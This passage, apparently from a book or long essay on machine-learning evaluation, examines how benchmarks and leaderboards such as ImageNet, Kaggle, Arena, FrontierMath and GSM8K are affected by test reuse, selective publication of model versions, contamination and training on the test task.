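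Few benchmarks use the Ladder, but researchers may behave as though theirs does. If they ignore small differences and change direction only when a model clearly beats the record, they get little more information from the test set than the Ladder would give them. Blum and Hardt suggested that this is one reason reusing a test set often does less harm than the worst case allows.

The explanation is weaker for leaderboards that publish results on many tasks. One model may set a record in mathematics, another in coding and a third in the average of the two, so many more submissions count as clear improvements. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) proved that the protection can disappear with relatively few criteria. For a small, fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only with log *k*. Once the number of criteria reaches about log *k*,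 the test set has to grow with √*k*, as it would if every submission received an accurate score.

Allouah and Duchi also ran attacks on saved results from four collections of language-model tests. Their programs sent each question at random to one of two existing models, then used the leaderboard's feedback to combine the luckiest choices. On HELM Lite, the attack produced a false winner, an entry that ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones, in 1% of trials when the leaderboard revealed only new records for the average score. The rate was 99% when the leaderboard also revealed the task scores of every entry that no earlier entry had matched or beaten on every task. The attack took 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the weakness it demonstrates affects ordinary development.

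### What happened when researchers wrote new tests

By 2019, researchers had spent nearly a decade competing on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. Many had tuned their models directly on the test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) measured the effect by building a new test set for each dataset. They took photographs from the same sources, followed the original labelling instructions and ran models from the previous decade on the new sets.

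Every model was less accurate on the new test sets, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. When an answer counts as correct if the right label is among the first five guesses, this model's loss was equivalent to about five years of progress.

This looks like proof of adaptive overfitting, but a drop can have three causes:

drop = effect of reusing the old test + difference in difficulty between the tests + luck in sampling

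Luck accounts for about one point at most, since the new ImageNet test has 10,000 images. To separate the other two causes, Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models. Researchers had developed the newer ones after many more rounds of tuning on the same images, so if reuse were to blame, the newer models should have lost the most. In fact they lost the least. AlexNet, from 2012, lost 12.5 points on ImageNet and the best model lost 10.7. The relationship was close to a straight line:

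new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Each additional point of accuracy on the original ImageNet test went with 1.11 additional points on the new one, and on CIFAR-10 with 1.69. The new images were probably just harder. When Recht and colleagues selected only the easiest images from their pool, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the original test. A harder test leaves good models more room to improve, so the slopes are not evidence that competition had made the models unusually robust.

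The order of the models hardly changed, but the model in first place fell to third and the model in fourth place rose to first. Both had an accuracy of 72.2% on the new test, and they had been only 0.4 points apart on the old one. The benchmark had correctly separated good models from mediocre ones, but it couldn't reliably identify the best of the leading models.

Kaggle's competitions allow a similar comparison without having to recreate a test. Kaggle splits each test set at random into a public part and a private part. Competitors see their public scores throughout the competition, and the private scores decide the winner. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined 120 competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) and found that any overfitting among the best entries typically amounted to less than one percentage point of accuracy. In one speech-recognition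 contest, competitors made 24,263 submissions against a public test of 3,171 recordings. The worst-case formula would put no limit on the error there, yet the top tenth of entries did slightly better on the private test than on the public one.

The exceptions had obvious explanations. One competition had a public test of 90 examples, and another drew about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues found more gaps between public and private scores than chance would produce, especially among the top entries, so some overfitting probably occurred. But competitors found it easier to improve their models than to exploit the test, perhaps because Kaggle limits how often they can submit.

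### ImageNot and the limits of a stable ranking

A new test set built the same way as the original may share its peculiarities. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) therefore built ImageNot, a dataset that is similar to ImageNet in size but otherwise as different as possible. ImageNet has many closely related classes, including 147 kinds of dog, and people checked its labels. ImageNot has 1,000 unrelated classes, and a program chose its images by their captions, so many labels are wrong.

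Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine important network designs, from AlexNet to vision transformers, from scratch on the new images. Accuracy was much lower, at about 40% to 60% compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the nine designs ranked in exactly the same order. Each also improved on earlier designs by about the same amount. They conclude that the field could have made the same progress with a very different dataset.

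That conclusion goes a little beyond the experiment. Researchers had invented and refined these designs while working on ImageNet, and the study included only the most influential ones. It shows that a leaderboard based on ImageNot would have ranked them in the same order, but not that researchers aiming at ImageNot would have invented them. The designs also had to be retrained, because a network trained on ImageNet can't label ImageNot classes such as cleats, so the stable ranking applies only to the designs and not to the finished models.

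Other datasets have given less encouraging results. *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) trained 500 randomly chosen network designs on several datasets. Designs that did well on ImageNet also tended to do well at classifying insects, but they tended to do worse on images of power lines. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023) tested designs on six datasets from practical applications. On four of them, designs newer than VGG, a 2014 network, brought little or no improvement, although they scored much higher on ImageNet. The nine designs in ImageNot differ greatly in quality, so their ranking is more likely to stay the same across datasets than a ranking of 500 random designs.

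For years, accuracy on new images rose along with ImageNet scores, and models kept their ranking. These studies therefore rule out the simplest version of Goodhart's law for ImageNet, in which only the score rises.

They do not show the improvement in fit that Barnesian performativity requires, though. A ranking that was right in 2012 and still right in 2019 had the same fit at both dates. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) has more direct evidence, which suggests that fit worsened. As models became much better at recognising objects, ImageNet became a worse way to compare the best of them. The paper collected corrected labels for ImageNet's test images and compared each model's accuracy on the old and new labels. The two were closely related among weaker models but less so among the best ones. Several models' answers were more accurate than the original labels, so a developer could gain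 points by teaching a model to reproduce ImageNet's mistakes.

### Hardt's argument for rankings

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems on his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Ladder, Kaggle and ImageNot papers, writes that accuracy figures do not carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but rankings do to a surprising degree. On this view, a benchmark can be useful for comparing models even when its scores are poor measures of their ability. Suppose one model scores 83% on ImageNet and 72% on almost identical photographs, while another scores 78% and 67%. Neither of the first model's scores establishes how well it recognizes images, but the comparison is still informative because that model leads on both sets.

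Rankings are more robust than accuracy figures because they depend only on differences between models. Harder images or wrong labels lower every model's score, but the order stays the same if the scores fall by similar amounts. Similar drops were a reasonable expectation in the ImageNet era, when competitors trained on the same images for one task. A ranking is also enough for Hardt's purpose of choosing the better of two methods. But a hospital that wants to know how often a model will miss a collapsed lung needs the accuracy figure itself.

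Hardt thinks this argument is harder to apply to language models for three reasons. The most immediate is that developers choose their own training data. One model may have been trained on thousands of problems like those in the test, and its rival on few. He compares them to two students, the weaker of whom may get the better mark by cramming. Unequal preparation changes the differences between models, so it can change their ranking in a way that harder photographs do not.

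The best-known fresh test set for language models gave mixed results. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems written to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance. People given 15 minutes solved about as many new problems as old ones.

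Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems in GSM1k than on GSM8K, with consistent drops in the Phi and Mistral families. The leading models of the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude, showed little or no drop. Phi-2 had overfitted and lost 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems, as many as a model 25 times its size. Several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did much worse on GSM1k, which Zhang and colleagues took as evidence of Goodhart's law. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's questions word for word tended to have larger drops, so contamination was probably part of the cause, along with any reuse of the test.

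Those results date from mid-2024, and no current model has trouble with grade-school arithmetic. Later checks on GSM8K found a different problem, which was that faulty questions had hidden a large difference between two models. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors on the original test, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on a version with the faulty questions cleaned up.

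In the most recent comparison, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeated a coding experiment called MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from the benchmark DeepSWE. The success rate of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and that of Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are larger than most of those on GSM1k, although changing a task can also make it harder. Kimi stayed ahead, but two models and 89 tasks are weak evidence that rankings are stable. Elsewhere in the paper, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base fell from first to last of four models when the researchers gave no credit for questions that a model could recite with their answers. This adjustment is harsh, because a model might have solved some of those questions anyway.

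Hardt's remedy for unequal preparation is to train every model on the same practice material just before the test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) tried a version that needs no separate practice material. Models ranked quite differently on GSM8K and on MathQA, another set of mathematics problems, before this training, but the two rankings were much more alike afterwards. So part of the original difference came from how familiar each model was with each test, and the published ranking on either test was a less accurate guide to mathematical ability than it appeared. Developers also have a reason to keep preparation unequal. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, analyse benchmarking as a game in which developers with models of unknown quality compete by spending resources to raise their scores.

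The second problem comes from combining many tasks into one ranking. Suppose a leaderboard orders models by the share of rivals they beat, averaged over three tasks. Model A beats model B on two tasks and loses on the third, so A leads by 67% to 33%. Then two weak models join. Both lose to A and B on the first two tasks, but on the third they beat A and lose to B. A still has 67%, but B now has 78% and takes the lead, although neither model has changed. Hardt notes that adding weak models has this effect on popular collections of tests, and that it gets worse as the tasks become more diverse. Ranking by average score would avoid this, but the order would then depend on how the organisers scale and weight each task.

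The third is that models are becoming better than the people who grade them. Developers can use one model to grade another, but such graders favour their own answers. Statisticians can correct this bias with a small sample of answers that experts have checked. But when the model under test is at least as good as the grader, even the best possible correction improves precision no more than doubling the number of expert-checked answers would. If experts check 500 answers, adding an automatic grader makes the result at best as precise as if they had checked 1,000.

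## How developers submit models to leaderboards

On the best-known chatbot leaderboard, developers can enter many versions of a model under code names, see each version's score, and release the one that did best. Kaggle, by contrast, shows competitors the private score that decides the winner only after the contest ends.

That leaderboard, Arena, began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Visitors ask whatever they like, so developers have no fixed list of questions to learn. By 22 November 2026, Arena's main ranking, which covers text, had 9.2 million votes on 427 models (Arena, 2026). In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) wrote that people were judging billions of dollars of investment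 by these scores.

### How votes become a score

If Arena published only the share of votes that each model won, a model could look strong because it had faced weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that is also common in sport and online games. It gives every competitor a strength, *π*, and assumes that

P(*i* beats *j*) = *πᵢ* / (*πᵢ* + *πⱼ*)

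Arena's software finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely, then converts them to points:

score = 400 × log₁₀(*π*) + constant

The constant doesn't affect the ranking. Leaving ties aside, a model with a 10-point lead over a rival should win 51.4% of the votes between them, and one with a 100-point lead should win 64%.

The method can compare two models that voters have never judged side by side. Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, and B wins 60% against model C. Then A is 1.5 times as strong as B and 2.25 times as strong as C, so it should win 69% of votes against C.

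*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines the conditions under which visitors' votes support sound inferences about how models compare. Visitors must keep asking much the same kinds of question, because a model that wins at casual conversation may lose at mathematics. The votes must connect all the models, directly or through common opponents. The votes behind a score must also be a fair sample of how the model performs.

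The share of Arena's questions in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. This matters because Arena regularly retires models, and a retired model that is good at Russian keeps a score from when few visitors wrote in Russian. In a simulation with four models, Singh and colleagues found that retiring one of them while the questions were changing altered the final ranking. They also found that Arena had effectively retired 205 of 243 models by almost never showing them to voters, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

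Some models appear in many more comparisons than others. Arena now adjusts its calculation for this, but the adjustment can't correct for unpublished scores.

### Publishing the best of many versions

Suppose a developer has 27 versions of a model that are all equally good, with a true score of 1,500. Each version's measured score has a standard error of 10 points, which is roughly the precision that 1,200 votes would give. Some versions will be lucky. If the developer publishes only the highest score, then

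expected published score = true score + *m* × standard error

where *m* depends on the number of versions:

| Versions tested | *m* | Expected inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 12 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

If a developer tests 27 equally good versions of a model and publishes only the best score, that score will be about 20 points too high. This is another case of regressional Goodhart, but here the developer selects the winner and no one else sees the other versions.

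A model that gained 20 points would win only 53% of votes against a model it had previously equalled, but scores at the top of the ranking are close together. In the week to 22 November 2026, the top ten models scored between 1,501 and 1,527, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a table of the results published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Another 20 points would have moved the tenth model up to second place. The leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, had a margin of error of 10 points either way because it was new and had only 4,262 votes.

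The inflation fades as new votes arrive, but by then the developer has already announced the launch-day score. If the lucky version had 1,200 votes in private and collects 10,800 more after its release, the private votes make up a tenth of the total and the expected inflation falls from 20 points to 2.

### What the 2025 audit found

Singh and colleagues combined records of 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find the private tests, they collected about 5,800 comparisons on the site and traced the anonymous models through their answers about their own identity. They traced 27 private versions to Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on Arena's separate ranking for models that handle images. They found ten from Google and one from the startup Reka on the main site, and none from academic laboratories.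 These counts are approximate because a model's answer about its developer can be wrong.

The researchers have a stake in the result. Several of them, including the lead author, work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that Arena was showing one of their models to voters less often than other companies' closed models. Their co-authors include researchers at Stanford, Princeton and the Allen Institute for AI, which also builds models.

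The paper's summary puts the simulated gain from testing ten versions at about 100 points, while its main text puts the gain from 20 versions at about 50. Both figures remain in the revised paper, but testing more versions can't produce a smaller gain under the same assumptions. By the formula above, measured scores would typically have to differ from their average by 65 points to produce the first gain and by 27 to produce the second. Arena objected in its reply that the original plot drew scores from a bell curve of arbitrary width. The 50-point figure accompanies a newer description, in which the researchers simulate votes and fit the Bradley-Terry model to them. The 100-point figure is therefore probably left over from the earlier version, and 50 is the better figure to quote, though it still depends on how much the simulated versions differ.

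Arena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Luck alone could plausibly produce a gain of that size. With 3,000 votes the standard error is about 6 points, which corresponds to a gain of 14 points in the table's last row, or somewhat less if many votes are ties.

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues also ran a test on the real site by entering the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, under two names without telling Arena that the copies were identical. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error overlapped. With errors of about 11 points each, two identical models will differ by about 12 points on average. This variation supports the researchers' point that a developer who may publish only the higher score can gain four places without improving the model.

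They then entered two different versions of a larger model that had both been candidates for release. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine other models ranked between them. The gap is a little more than twice its standard error, so voters probably did prefer one version to the other.

### Who gets the voters' questions

A developer that runs its own model for Arena also receives every question visitors put to it, which gives it a free sample of what voters will ask next. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the December 2024 questions they examined came up again word for word in January.

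"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimates that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Chatbot Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models had received a combined 29.7%. Developers get more data when they test more private versions. When Cohere went from one version to three, its share of the questions rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

Arena accused the researchers of undercounting open models by leaving out those, such as Llama, whose weights are public but whose training data and code are not. Arena put the open share at 40.9%, while the original paper put it at 8.8%. The revised paper counts both models with only public weights (29.7%) and fully open models (8.9%), which brings its total close to Arena's. Arena says the imbalance exists because it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and the largest companies often have several of the best models.

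To measure how useful such data is, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model for the same amount of training each. Arena data made up 0% of the first copy's training data, 30% of the second's and 70% of the third's. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. The researchers tested each copy on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's visitors, using GPT-4o to judge its answers against those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They also tested academic knowledge with MMLU.

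| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, and the MMLU score fell slightly. If human voters had agreed with GPT-4o, the improvement would have added about 200 points to the model's rating relative to that opponent, far more than a developer could gain by picking the highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions.

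Arena objected that no humans voted in this experiment. ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but that figure comes from models whose developers had not all trained on Arena's data in this way. Training to please visitors might raise GPT-4o's ratings more than the visitors' own. The flat MMLU score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows only that the model did not gain academic knowledge, which nobody would expect from practice at answering chat questions. It would have been better to test whether people using a different chat service preferred the new answers.

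### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and advertised an Arena score that put it in second place. The score came from a different version than the one people could download. Meta had customised this version, named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", to appeal to voters, and its answers tended to be long, chatty and full of emojis.

Arena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a customised model. Arena released more than 2,000 of its comparisons so that the public could see what voters had preferred. It also added the downloadable version to the ranking, where it ranked about 32nd. A difference of 30 places is too large to attribute to luck. Voters did prefer the experimental model, but its score gave little information about the one Meta was offering.

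Three weeks later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, discussed the episode on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He argued that optimising for such leaderboards had often led Meta astray, and Willison quotes him as saying that the company would now "index primarily on the products". Zuckerberg had an obvious reason to play down a ranking that had just embarrassed Meta, but the company could also see how people used its products, which Arena could not.

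### Luck and real preference

Arena argues that private testing helps developers find their best models, and that any sizeable gain must come from a better model. The example of 27 equal versions can't show this effect because it assumes that no version is better than another. Suppose instead that the versions' true scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, as large as the measurement error. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of about 14, and the best of the 27 will score about 28 points above average. Half of that lead is luck and will disappear as new visitors vote, but the other 14 points will remain because voters do prefer this version.

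New votes on Arena therefore work like a fresh test. They reveal fairly quickly when a model's score was lucky, which most benchmarks can't do. But they don't show whether a model that voters prefer is better in any other respect.

Voters may prefer an answer because it is longer or better laid out. LMSYS (2024), the group that ran the leaderboard at the time, introduced "style control" to separate the effect of style from that of substance. The method adds differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases to the Bradley-Terry calculation, which then estimates how each model would do if both answers had the same style. The correction is useful but rough, since some answers are long because they contain more information, and tone is harder to count than headings.

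The voters are also an unusual group. Singh and colleagues suggest that many are software developers, and note that a sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. Arena limited questions to 12,000 characters, which excluded most work on long documents.

Whether the score became less accurate depends on what Arena claims to measure. If it claims to measure only which answers its visitors prefer, the experimental Maverick deserved its rank, and developers who train on visitors' questions are improving at what the leaderboard measures. But the site presents the ranking as showing which model is best at everyday chat, and many readers take it as a ranking of general ability. The evidence suggests that Goodhart's law applies to these broader claims. The training experiment improved performance on Arena-style questions without improving academic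 knowledge, and Zuckerberg's account suggests that winning votes did not make Meta's products better. Neither is conclusive, since nobody followed the same models from Arena into ordinary use.

### Arena's rules and owners in 2026

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to permanently publish every score, including those from private tests, and to set a limit, such as three, on how many versions a developer may test at once. Arena did neither. Its policy as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test multiple versions anonymously, as capacity allows. Each version stays up until it has at least 1,000 votes or the developer withdraws it. Arena then privately tells the developer the result and removes the version.

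Other rules have become stricter. If a developer releases a model after testing it anonymously, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer can also launch a model on Arena shortly before its general release. Arena addresses the Maverick problem by requiring the developer to confirm in writing that the two versions are identical, and by removing the model if they turn out to differ. Arena also now keeps a public list of retired models.

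Arena defends private testing by arguing that companies already compare many versions internally, and that its site lets the public take part. But a company that picks its best version with an internal test and enters only that one gets an unbiased score, because luck in the first test doesn't carry over to the second. Scores become inflated when the votes used to choose a version also count towards its published score. Arena could prevent this by discarding the private votes when a model is released, and developers would still learn which version people preferred.

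All developers formally have the same access to testing on Arena. In its reply to the audit, Arena pointed out that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. The policy still favours companies that can afford to produce many versions of a model.

Arena became a company in April 2025, and that September it began selling detailed analysis, based on its users' judgements, to the AI developers it ranks and to other firms. The credit-rating agencies that let banks download their models were in a similar position. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that Arena's annualised revenue reached $100 million by June 2026. HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that investors valued it at $3.1 billion that October. Arena depends on its reputation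 for fairness, which gives it a reason to resist pressure from customers, but forbidding a kind of testing that its largest customers value would be costly.

### Choosing the test settings

A developer can also raise a score by changing how the test is run. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of completing each task in a benchmark. With one attempt per task, it will score about 40%. If the developer allows four independent attempts and counts a task as solved when any of them succeeds, the same model will score about 87%. Either figure can be useful, but comparing one company's four-attempt score with another's single-attempt score would be a mistake.

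Reiter (2025) describes a case involving SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug fixes in Python projects. Alejandro Cuadron tested OpenAI's o1 model on it and got a much lower score than OpenAI had reported. Reiter attributes the gap to changes OpenAI made to the test, which were perhaps justifiable but made comparison with other systems meaningless, and he calls this gaming. The term seems fair if a company sets its own best score beside rivals' scores from a different set-up. It would be too harsh as a general rule, because a model needs some surrounding software to fix bugs and no choice of software is neutral.

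Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), its policy dated 30 April, let developers choose a public model's system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before the user's question. An instruction to be warm and use plenty of headings might win votes without any change to the model. The October policy no longer mentions this option.

The model names in the November rankings also include a setting for how much effort a model puts into reasoning before it answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 appears at "Max" in the text ranking and at "xHigh" in the web design ranking. Publishing the setting is better than hiding it, but the labels can still confuse readers. 凤凰网 lists Gemini 4 Neon at "High" with 1,513 points, while Arena's own page for the same week lists it at "xHigh" with 1,512. A customer who runs a model at a lower setting may not get the performance that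 earned the score.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Some developers have had access to a benchmark's problems before reporting their results on it. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a collection of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. Existing models could solve fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25%. Epoch AI disclosed around the same time that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, and later confirmed that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted that the group should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them.

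Besiroglu added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and there is no public evidence that it broke the agreement. But even without training on the test, a developer that has the solutions can gain an advantage over competitors that don't. It can see which kinds of mathematics to train its model on, or score many versions of the model against the solutions and keep the best, as developers do on Arena.

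The public release of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had used more computing power and a different version of o3 for the earlier score, and Epoch AI had since changed the set of problems, so the difference does not prove that the earlier score was improper.

Epoch AI's remedy was to withhold the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI, so that it could compare a model's results on those problems with its results on the rest. This is a good check, but the sample is small. For a model that solves a quarter of the 50 problems, the standard error is about six percentage points. The comparison would clearly reveal a model that had memorised most of the other solutions, but it could not distinguish a five-point advantage from luck.

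## Training on test questions, similar questions and automatic graders

FrontierMath's problems are secret, but most benchmark questions are public and copied across the web. Developers collect much of their training data there, so a model may be trained on test questions by accident. Developers can also train on reworded questions, on other questions in the same format or subject, or on practice tasks with the same kind of grader.

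| Training material | What a model can learn | How researchers can detect the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions, word for word | The answers to those questions | Search the training data for matching text, or see whether the model recites the test |
| Reworded or translated test questions | The same answers, whatever the wording | Compare meanings instead of words, or use a fresh test |
| Other questions in the same format | How to answer that type of question | Ask the same questions in another format |
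| Other material on the same subject | The subject, or the parts of it that the benchmark covers | Use other tests of the construct |
| Practice tasks with the same kind of grader | How to do such tasks, or how to satisfy the grader | Change the tasks, or read the records of how the model passed |

Researchers agree that developers should avoid training on test questions in any wording, which is contamination. They agree much less about training on the other materials, which are benchmark-like data.

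### Copies of the test

Developers who want to keep a test out of their training data usually search for runs of words that occur in both. A common rule counts a question as contaminated if 13 words in a row match. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that 175 of the 450 questions in a logic test failed this check, because the test and the training data came from the same pool of puzzles. The team had checked its other sources but not this pool, which it assumed was only for evaluation. Removing the 175 questions changed the scores of different versions of the model by 0.7 to 22.2 points. Because the effect varies this much between versions, developers who compare them on a contaminated test can easily choose the wrong one.

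Most companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders have to look for traces of test questions in a model's answers. One method is a quiz in which an AI model rewrites each question several times and the model under test has to pick out the original. With five options, a model that has never seen the question should succeed about 20% of the time. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) used this method on medical exam questions. The results are imprecise. When *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) repeated the quiz with identical GSM8K questions under different dataset names, models' results differed by 9.7 points on average and by as much as 23.

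Recitation is better evidence that a model was trained on test questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* looked for it in four base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained further as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted the additional test questions that it wrote out in full with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, together with the official solutions. It also reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K's test questions. DeepSeek's model reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and 0.8% of GSM8K.

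One of the exercises ERNIE wrote out contained the original's misspelling "examble". Nobody could guess that from the other exercises, so the training data almost certainly included HumanEval, though this doesn't show that Baidu put it there on purpose. A model's failure to recite a test is much weaker evidence that it didn't train on it. None of the four models reproduced any of MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but they may still have trained on it. A model can also reproduce a question that wasn't in its training data. All four models appeared to recite 13–14% of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, but its questions come in nearly identical pairs, so a model shown one can produce the other.

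When the researchers gave no credit for questions that ERNIE could recite, its GSM8K score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%. Its real ability is somewhere between those figures, and finding out where would take a new test.

### Reworded questions

A search for matching words will not find a translated test question. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two of Nvidia's models, describes examples that the company removed from its training data. Several were MATH-500 problems in Chinese, and some of these asked for a quantity derived from the original answer, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. In others, the answer to a question from Humanity's Last Exam appeared as an intermediate step in the solution to a different problem. These examples share almost no text with the benchmark, but a model trained on them can still learn the answer.

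Contamination can also come from datasets derived from a benchmark, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research. In July 2026, shortly after a German consortium of research institutes and companies released the language model Soofi S, outside users found reworded benchmark questions in its openly documented training data. The questions came from GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, and from its GPQA Diamond subset. Some were in English and others in machine-translated German.

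The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) summarises the explanation in the developers' revised report. The consortium had intended one dataset to contain only reworded questions from the training sets of 25 benchmarks, to teach the model their formats. The software that assembled the dataset took everything labelled "train". GPQA has no training set, and the website Hugging Face stores all of GPQA's test questions under that label. An audit found the same problem with three more benchmarks, none of which the team had used to evaluate Soofi S.

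Nobody noticed the leak during training. The model's GPQA score rose from 32.3 to 43.4 points, but gradually and at about the same pace as its other test scores. Developers therefore can't rely on a sudden jump to reveal a leak. When the model launched, The Decoder credited the German training data with a 9.6-point improvement on GPQA Diamond over an Nvidia model of the same design. It is now impossible to tell how much of that improvement came from the leaked questions.

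*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026), the developers' own report, excludes GPQA and a group of held-out benchmarks that the team withdrew from the model's overall English and German scores. Dropping GPQA did not change the order of the 16 models in the comparison. The team now checks its training data against every test question instead of trusting labels. A company with secret training data could make the same mistake without anyone outside finding out. The misleading label might explain why ERNIE reproduced 34.6% of GPQA's main set, but it can't explain the GSM8K result, because GSM8K has a separate training set.

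If only part of a test has leaked, researchers can compare a model's scores on that part and on the rest. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) creates this situation deliberately by training models on 660 of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, either in the original words or reworded, and holding back the other 659. If the two halves are equally difficult, any advantage on the leaked half comes from having seen those questions.

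### Practice in the format of the test

The practice questions that the Soofi team meant to use would probably have raised its scores, though they would not have been contamination. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) coined the term "training on the test task" for any training that uses knowledge about the tasks in a test. Examples include adding exam-style questions to the data, and trying several mixtures of training data and keeping the one that gives the best benchmark scores. The three researchers consider training on the test task acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

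They tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. To compare older and newer models that had used the same amount of computation, they fitted this equation:

accuracy = *r* + *α* × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN*

*C* is the amount of computation used in training, *r* is the score from guessing, *c* is the point at which models begin to beat guessing, and *α* is how fast they improve after that. *N* is 1 for models from after November 2023, around the time developers began to describe such practices in their reports, and 0 for older ones. So *θ* is the newer models' advantage over older ones trained with the same amount of computation.

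The newer models' advantage over the older ones was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The gap shrank to half a point on both benchmarks. The older models improved a lot and the newer ones only a little, probably because the newer ones had already had similar training.

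The newer models' results on MMLU might have reflected more knowledge, or just more skill at multiple-choice tests. To find out which, the researchers varied the format. Normally the prompt lists four lettered options and the model picks one. In the alternative format, the prompt contains only the question, and the researchers check which of the four answers the model gives the highest probability. They did the same with ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

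| Benchmark | Gap without lettered options | Gap with lettered options | Gap with options, after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The gaps are in percentage points, and only those in the middle column are statistically significant. For a given amount of computation, the newer models were much better at choosing between lettered options, but their knowledge was not noticeably greater. They are unlikely to have memorised the questions, because they began to outperform the older models on ARC and HellaSwag once the researchers put those tests into MMLU's format.

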